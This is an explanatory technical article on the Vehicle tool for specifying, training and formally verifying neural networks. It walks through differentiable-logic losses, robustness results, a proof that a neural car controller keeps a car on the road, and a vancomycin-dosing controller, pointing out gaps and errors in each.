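A differentiable logic translates a true-or-false statement into a number that training can reduce. The tutorial introduces the idea with the property f(0) > 2, where f is a network with one input and one output. Knowing only that the property is false is of little use in training, because it doesn't show which way to adjust the network. The chapter therefore replaces truth values with numbers, where negative means true and positive means false.

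It then prints the loss as f(0) − 2, which has the wrong sign. If f(0) is 5, the property holds, but this formula gives 3, which means false. Reducing the loss would push f(0) down until the property failed. The correct loss, 2 − f(0), gives −3 when f(0) is 5 and falls as f(0) rises.

An example in the *Differentiable Logics* section of Vehicle's manual has the subtraction in the right direction. It translates x > y as max(0, y − x), so the property f(0) > 2 becomes max(0, 2 − f(0)). This loss is zero once the property holds, so it doesn't push f(0) any higher. It is also zero when f(0) is exactly 2, although the strict inequality is false there. The manual notes that this logic treats `>` and `>=` alike.

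Larger properties need rules for "and" and "or". In product logic, truth values run from 0 for false to 1 for true, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Suppose a picture shows a 7, and the network gives the label 7 a score of 6, the label 1 a score of 10 and the label 9 a score of 9. The property requires the label 7 to score at least as high as each of the other two.

Flinkow and colleagues give each comparison a truth value of 1 minus the shortfall divided by the sum of the two sizes:

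- 7 against 1: 1 − 4/16 = 0.75
- 7 against 9: 1 − 3/15 = 0.80
- both together: 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

The loss is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If training raises the score for 7 from 6 to 8, the two values become about 0.89 and 0.94, and the loss falls to about 0.16. The property is still false, but the lower loss means the network is closer to satisfying it.

Casadio and colleagues write that classification robustness has no usable loss because picking the highest score is not differentiable. In this example, Vehicle's `advises` avoids that operation by comparing scores one pair at a time, and each comparison has a loss.

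Other logics have different trade-offs. Gödel logic uses the smaller value for "and", so raising the larger one doesn't change the result. In product logic, any improvement raises the result, but only slightly when both values are low. DL2, a system designed for neural networks, uses penalties, where 0 means true, and adds them for "and". In the example, its penalty would fall from 7 to 3.

### The training loop

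Vehicle turns each property in a specification into a Python function that takes a network and returns a loss. In each round, the training program does the following:

1. It runs the network on the data and computes the task loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers.
2. It calls Vehicle's function, which searches the permitted inputs for ones that violate the property. By default this search uses the Fast Gradient Sign Method.
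3. It adds the two losses, usually with weights, as α × task loss + (1 − α) × specification loss.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the total.

The tutorial's code sets α to 0.5 and repeats this 50 times for a network with eight hidden neurons and three data points. The chapter gives no results for a retrained clothing classifier, so it's unclear whether the method would have fixed the one that failed. Readers can test this in the hard exercise on Fashion MNIST.

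Users should also choose the logic explicitly, because Vehicle's *Training with a specification* gives Vehicle's own logic as the default in one place and DL2 in another.

### How well the training works

A low specification loss doesn't prove the property, because the search in step 2 may miss the worst input. Flinkow and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained small MNIST networks to keep the true digit's raw score at 3 or more for any change up to 0.4, attacked them, and then used Vehicle and Marabou to check 500 test pictures. (They used Vehicle only for verification, and their own code for training.)

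| Training | Accuracy | Withstood attack at 0.4 | Verified at 0.1 | Verified at 0.2 | Verified at 0.3 | Verified at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.50% | 79.68% | 195 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| With DL2 | 93.07% | 100% | 495 | 384 | 183 | 73 |
| With fuzzy logic | 94.87% | 100% | 498 | 368 | 157 | 27 |

Training on the property clearly helped. At 0.2, the number of verified pictures rose from 3 to well over 350, while accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. But the attack results greatly overstated robustness. At 0.4, the attack found no counterexample for the DL2 network, while Marabou found one for 283 of the 500 pictures. Marabou verified another 73 and reached its limit of 30 seconds per picture on the remaining 144.

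Networks can also satisfy a property in unintended ways. In one experiment, Flinkow and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and rules such as "if the picture is probably a cat, then dog must be at least as likely as frog". A network can obey this rule by never answering "cat". With product logic, the rules held for 99.93% of randomly altered pictures, but accuracy fell from 62.83% to 13.06%, little better than guessing. With DL2, accuracy rose slightly to 65.54%, and the share of pictures that withstood attack rose from 36.96% to 61.69%.

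No logic was best throughout. Networks trained with fuzzy logic withstood attacks on standard robustness better than those trained with DL2, scoring 93.47% compared with 80.82% on MNIST, but DL2 led to more verified pictures at 0.4 in the experiment above. Flinkow and colleagues concluded that a logic's theoretical properties mattered less than whether it provided a strong training signal, and that the results depended heavily on the task and settings.

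Certified training methods give stronger guarantees. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that these methods can usually express only a limited range of properties, a restriction that differentiable logics were meant to remove.

### Is an epsilon-ball the right specification?

Even a perfect score would establish robustness only near the pictures tested. Cordeiro and colleagues class robustness as a "geometric" property, meaning that it doesn't refer to what the data means. Ideally, a specification would cover every picture the network will be given in use, but that set usually has no precise definition, so the specification covers small balls around known pictures instead.

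They are a poor substitute in some respects. Shifting a sharply drawn digit sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along its edges from black to white. The digit is still the same, but the new picture lies far outside any ball the tutorial could verify. The tutorial's argument that a larger epsilon makes new pictures more likely to fall inside a verified region is also weak for images, because two people's 7s will almost always differ by a large amount at some pixel. The verified share therefore describes the network's behaviour near the chosen pictures, and Flinkow and colleagues note that checking all 10,000 MNIST test pictures would guarantee nothing about new ones.

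An epsilon-ball specification requires no knowledge of the subject, so anyone with a labelled data set can write one, and a counterexample at a small radius is usually a real fault. The Vehicle tutorial claims no more for epsilon-balls than this. Vehicle's introduction describes the available properties as limited and says that the question of which ones people want and can verify "still stands as a big research question".

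Meaningful constraints are easier to write for a classifier's outputs than for its inputs. Flinkow and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier so that the combined probability of each group of related signs, such as speed limits, had to be either very low or very high. The classifier could still mistake one speed limit for another, but it was less likely to split its probability between a speed limit and a stop sign. The share of pictures that withstood attack rose from 63.61% to between 88% and 95%, depending on the logic used, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The permitted changes to each picture were still defined by an epsilon-ball.

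In *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues argue that balls fit other kinds of data even less well. For example, a ball around the numerical form of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence. They propose regions with separate lower and upper limits for each input, which suit controllers particularly well. A controller's inputs are physical measurements, so engineers can set each limit from what they know about safe and unsafe readings rather than from examples in a data set.

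## The car controller: from a verified network to a proof about the whole system

The tutorial's fifth chapter is about a controller of this kind, a neural network that steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road. Marabou can verify properties of the network only, so the chapter combines its result with an Agda proof about the rest of the system, including the road, the wind and the passage of time.

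### The road, the wind and the car

The road is 6 units wide. The car's position is its sideways distance from the centre line, so the car is on the road when its position is between −3 and 3. A sensor measures the position with an error of at most 0.25. At each step, the network receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

Komendantskaya and colleagues model a step with four equations, slightly simplified here:

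```
newWindSpeed = windSpeed + windShift
newPosition  = position + velocity + newWindSpeed
newSensor    = newPosition + sensorError
newVelocity  = velocity + controller newSensor sensor
```

Wind speed is the distance the wind would push the car in one step. The theorem is that if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

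Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore published the original problem, which had no neural network, in 1990. The Imandra notebook *Verifying a simple autonomous vehicle controller in Imandra* re-creates it using only whole numbers. Its hand-written controller's only inputs are which side of the centre line the car is on now and which side it was on one step earlier. Vehicle's version adds fractional measurements, sensor errors and the network. Both versions let the wind and the car's sideways velocity grow without limit, which is unrealistic.

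### Splitting the proof in two

The theorem covers journeys of any length, so simulating a finite number of steps can't prove it. Daggitt and colleagues note that automatic tools for analysing a network together with its surroundings rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. A person can cover every step by induction, which means finding a condition that holds at the start and showing that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next.

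The induction needs some information about the controller. Call its output c, the current reading x and the previous reading y. The proof then consists of two statements:

- Any controller that satisfies |c + 2x − y| < 1.25, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, keeps the car on the road. A person proves this in Agda.
- This particular network satisfies that property. Marabou proves this.

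The chapter presents the property without deriving it and links to the full Agda proof, but the reasoning is short enough to do by hand. Let S be the sum of the car's position, its velocity and the wind speed, and suppose S is between −2 and 2.

1. The next position is S plus the wind shift. The shift is at most 1 in either direction, so the next position is between −3 and 3, and the car is still on the road.
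2. Sensor errors are at most 0.25, so both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, and the controller's property applies.
3. By the second equation, the old velocity plus the new wind speed equals the new position minus the old position. The next value of S is therefore 2(new position) − (old position) + c.
4. The controller has readings, not true positions. Replacing the positions with x and y changes the result by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75.
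5. If c + 2x − y is between −1.25 and 1.25, the next value of S is between −2 and 2, and the argument can start again.

The argument also depends on a safe starting state. In the 2022 version of the example, Komendantskaya and colleagues set the initial position, velocity, wind speed and sensor reading to zero, but this assumption is missing from the tutorial's wording of the theorem. The theorem is false without some such assumption, because a car that starts at position 3 in still air can be at position 4 one step later, before the controller has had any effect.

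The same bound fits the 1990 problem. Imandra's proof lists 13 "good" pairs of numbers, one for position and one for wind and velocity combined, and the numbers in each pair add up to between −2 and 2.

The formula c = y − 2x satisfies the property exactly, since c + 2x − y is then zero. This table follows a car with that controller through three steps of changing wind and maximum sensor error:

| Step | Wind shift | Sensor error | Wind | Position | Reading | c | Velocity | S |
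|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | +0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.75 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | −5.75 | −3.5 | −0.75 |

One line of arithmetic therefore solves the problem without a network. Komendantskaya and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, calling the size of their network "complete overkill". A more realistic controller would also have to reach waypoints or avoid obstacles, and the property would then protect the car while the network handled those tasks.

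The property also does not require good steering. A controller that returned y − 2x + 1 would satisfy it, but with a steady wind and a perfect sensor it would hold the car one unit off centre forever. For the 1990 controller, Imandra also proves that the car returns to the centre line if the wind stays constant for at least four steps. Vehicle's version leaves out this second theorem.

### From metres to Marabou's variables

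In the 2025 version of the example, the specification converts each reading from metres to the scale the network uses. It adds 4 and divides by 8, which maps the range −4 to 4 onto the range 0 to 1. To bridge this embedding gap, Vehicle has to undo the rescaling when it writes the queries, and with two inputs the work is easy to check by hand.

Let x0 and x1 be the network's rescaled inputs and y0 its output. Reversing the rescaling gives

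x = 8·x0 − 4 and y = 8·x1 − 4.

The limits on the readings become (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. The expression in the property becomes

y0 + 2(8·x0 − 4) − (8·x1 − 4) = 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 − 4.

A network can break the property in two ways, so there are two queries. If the expression is −1.25 or lower, adding 4 to both sides gives 2.75. If it is 1.25 or higher, the same step gives 5.25, and Vehicle reverses the signs to write this as a "less than or equal to" constraint. The two queries that Komendantskaya and colleagues published match this calculation:

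```
Both queries:  0.09375 <= x0 <= 0.90625
               0.09375 <= x1 <= 0.90625

Query 1:        16.0x0 - 8.0x1 + y0 <=  2.75
Query 2:       -16.0x0 + 8.0x1 - y0 <= -5.25
```

Vehicle does the substitution automatically, using standard methods for eliminating variables from equations and inequalities.

The Vehicle tutorial still shows a specification without the rescaling, as in the 2022 version. This specification is correct for a network trained on readings in metres, but if the network expects numbers between 0 and 1, Marabou would check the wrong inputs.

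### Exporting the result to Agda

Samuel Teuber and colleagues have also split a safety proof in this way, but they joined the two halves with pen and paper. Vehicle makes the connection in software. The learner runs two commands:

```
vehicle verify --specification spec.vcl \
  --network controller:controller.onnx \
  --verifier Marabou --cache controller-result

vehicle export --target Agda \
  --cache controller-result \
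  --output WindControllerSpec.agda
```

The second command writes an Agda file. Its most important lines, shortened, are:

```
postulate controller : Input → Tensor ℚ (1 ∷ [])

safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
safe = checkSpecification ...
```

The word `postulate` declares a function called `controller`, with two numbers as input and one as output, without defining it. Agda doesn't have the network's weights and can't run it. The next line states the property, and the last one calls a macro, a small program that runs while Agda checks the file. The macro uses Vehicle to check whether the network passed verification, and Agda accepts the result. The learner can then import `safe` into the induction proof as an established fact.

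Vehicle keeps a proof cache because running Marabou every time Agda checks a file would be too slow. In 2022, Marabou needed about 20 seconds for the two queries on a mid-range laptop, and Agda users often recheck their files several times a minute. The cache stores the results along with the location and hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) of each network and data file. When the macro runs, Vehicle recomputes the hashes. If somebody has retrained the network since verification, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails.

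This protection has gaps. According to Vehicle's manual, Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the generated file or when that file changes, so it can miss a new network within a single session. If the user exports without a cache, the property becomes a plain assumption with no link to any result. In 2022 Komendantskaya and colleagues also warned that a careless or malicious user could edit the property in the generated file. Vehicle also stored a hash of that file, but couldn't recheck the hash because an Agda macro had no way to get its own file's location.

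### What the prover has to trust

People use theorem provers because a small, well-tested core checks every step. Vehicle weakens this advantage, since the safety theorem also depends on Marabou and on Vehicle's translation. If Vehicle gave a statement one meaning in the Marabou query and another in the Agda file, Agda would accept a property that nobody had verified.

Daggitt and colleagues accept that the concern is valid, but argue that the risk is low in practice because Vehicle's language is far smaller than a prover's logic and because Vehicle simplifies specifications further before exporting them. They add that earlier attempts to put trained networks inside provers were slow and supported only three kinds of operation, whereas PyTorch has about 3,500.

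The paper's appendix, which prints the files Vehicle generated for the car in each prover, shows how easily a mismatch could arise. The Agda and Imandra files rescale a reading as (x + 4)/8, but the printed Rocq file has no brackets around the sum, so Rocq would calculate x + 4/8. This may only be a misprint. If Vehicle did omit the brackets, the Rocq file assumes a property of inputs that Marabou never checked, and the safety proof could still succeed, because it treats the network as an unknown function.

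The formal guarantees are weakest for this part of Vehicle. By 2025 Komendantskaya and colleagues had proved in Agda that the translations into loss functions and verifier queries are sound, and that the two agree in a general sense. They had not done the same for the export to provers. (The compiler itself is a Haskell program, so these proofs don't rule out coding mistakes.)

The 2026 paper adds a soundness theorem for one stage of the export. Provers distinguish between Booleans, which they can compute, and propositions, which need a proof. Vehicle's users write `Bool` for both, so the export uses Vehicle's type checker to tell them apart. A condition such as `x <= 0` inside an `if` must be a Boolean, while a statement about every possible input must be a proposition. If a specification uses one function in both ways, the export produces two copies of it. Daggitt and colleagues prove on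 paper that this stage preserves meaning, assuming that the type checker and related parts are correct. Their theorem doesn't cover the final step of writing the code in each prover's syntax, where missing brackets would arise.

The long-term plan is for the verifier to output a certificate, a proof that its answer is correct, which the theorem prover would check itself instead of trusting the verifier. Other researchers have extended verifiers to produce such proofs, and Imandra has a verified checker for them. Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect this work to Vehicle "seamlessly", but had not done so by the 2026 paper. A certificate would remove the need to trust Marabou's search, but it would not by itself show that the query and the exported property have the same meaning.

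### From one prover to four

The first version of the car proof used a network with more than 20,000 nodes. In 2022, Komendantskaya and colleagues described this as an improvement of three orders of magnitude over recent Coq proofs, which had involved networks of only 10 or 20 nodes. The comparison is a little unfair, since those proofs represented the network inside the prover and Vehicle leaves it outside. But it does show the benefit of leaving the network outside, because the Agda proof is the same length for a network of any size.

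For the 2026 paper, presented at the ICFP conference, Daggitt and colleagues repeated the car proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They report how much code each connection needed:

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor library in the prover (lines) | 192 | 939 | 783 (already existed) | 1,055 |
| Other code in the prover (lines) | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
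| Haskell code in Vehicle (lines) | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Supports the proof cache | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These additions are small compared with the 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 lines of Python behind training and verification. Daggitt says that supporting a new prover takes about 800 lines of Haskell and 200 lines in the prover itself, not counting the tensor library, which the group had to write for every prover except Isabelle/HOL.

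Without the cache, users of Isabelle/HOL and Imandra must make sure for themselves that the exported property still matches the network.

Isabelle/HOL has a different advantage in that every theorem that depends on the network visibly carries the property as an assumption. Vehicle exports the property as part of a "locale", a named set of assumptions. Daggitt and colleagues suggest users could later replace the assumption with a checked certificate and keep all the theorems built on it.

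The developers supported Agda first because they knew it well. They now describe it as "severely lacking in library support" for this kind of work. Agda has no standard representation of real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as fractions, which is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh. This matters little for a car that moves in discrete steps, but proofs about systems that change continuously need calculus, so the group turned to Rocq for those.

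### A drug-dosing controller

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. Two 2026 papers describe a neural network that chooses the dose. Daggitt's ICFP paper uses it to show that Vehicle can support proofs about continuous systems. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the patients, the data and the training. Komendantskaya, Alistair Sirman and Alessandro Bruni worked on both papers, but Daggitt is not an author of the second.

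The network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It returns a dose. The proof has the same two parts as the car's:

- If every dose is small enough for the current concentration plus the new dose's peak to stay within the safe limit, the concentration never exceeds that limit. Rocq checks this part.
- The network always chooses such a dose. Marabou checks this part.

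The Rocq proof uses induction on the number of doses. It assumes that the patient never receives a dose before the previous one has peaked. When a new dose is given, the amount of drug left from earlier doses is therefore already falling, so it can never contribute more than its current level from then on.

The body's response to a single dose D after time t follows the formula

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

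where kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is a volume of blood. The curve is not linear in time, which would rule out Marabou. But its peak always comes at the same time, ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and the height of the peak is a fixed multiple of the dose. With the example's constants (kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10), the multiple is about 0.0415. If the safe limit is 30 and the current concentration is 20, the network may give a dose of up to about 240. Marabou can check a rule of this form.

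The multiple involves exponentials that may be irrational, which Vehicle can't represent. Users therefore supply upper and lower bounds as parameters, and Rocq proves that the bounds are correct. A violation here means exceeding the limit, which is a strict inequality, and Marabou can't handle those. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the property in two. Below 99% of the safe limit, the total must stay strictly under the limit, and above 99% the dose must be less than 0.001, which they treat as zero.

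The finished Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and covers any number of doses at any time. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first such proof for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose theorem prover. The proof holds for any positive constants as long as kₐ and kₑ differ. However, Marabou checks one set of constants at a time, so a patient with different constants needs a new verification run.

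The total in the theorem counts only the doses that the controller gives. It leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood, although that drug affects the choice of the first dose. The theorem as printed therefore fully rules out an overdose only for patients who start with none of the drug, though the same argument would probably extend to the others.

The proof also fixes the patient's temperature and white cell count at their starting values. Sirman and colleagues say that changes in them don't affect safety, but this is true only while both stay within the ranges that Marabou checked. The checked range for white cell count starts at 7.5 thousand per microlitre. Many healthy people have lower counts, so a recovering patient's count could fall below that range.

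The patient model is deliberately simplified. It treats the body as a single container, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it.

The training data are synthetic too. Sirman and colleagues simulated 50 patients for 24 days, using a simple rule to choose a dose every 12 hours, and trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons to imitate the rule. Daggitt and colleagues report that they also used Vehicle's specification in training, which they had not done for the car.

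Neither paper tests whether the network treats infections well, so a controller that gave almost no vancomycin would pass every check. Daggitt's June 2026 slides list the safety of a drug-delivery system among Vehicle's "real world uses". He may be referring to this study, in which all the patients were simulated.
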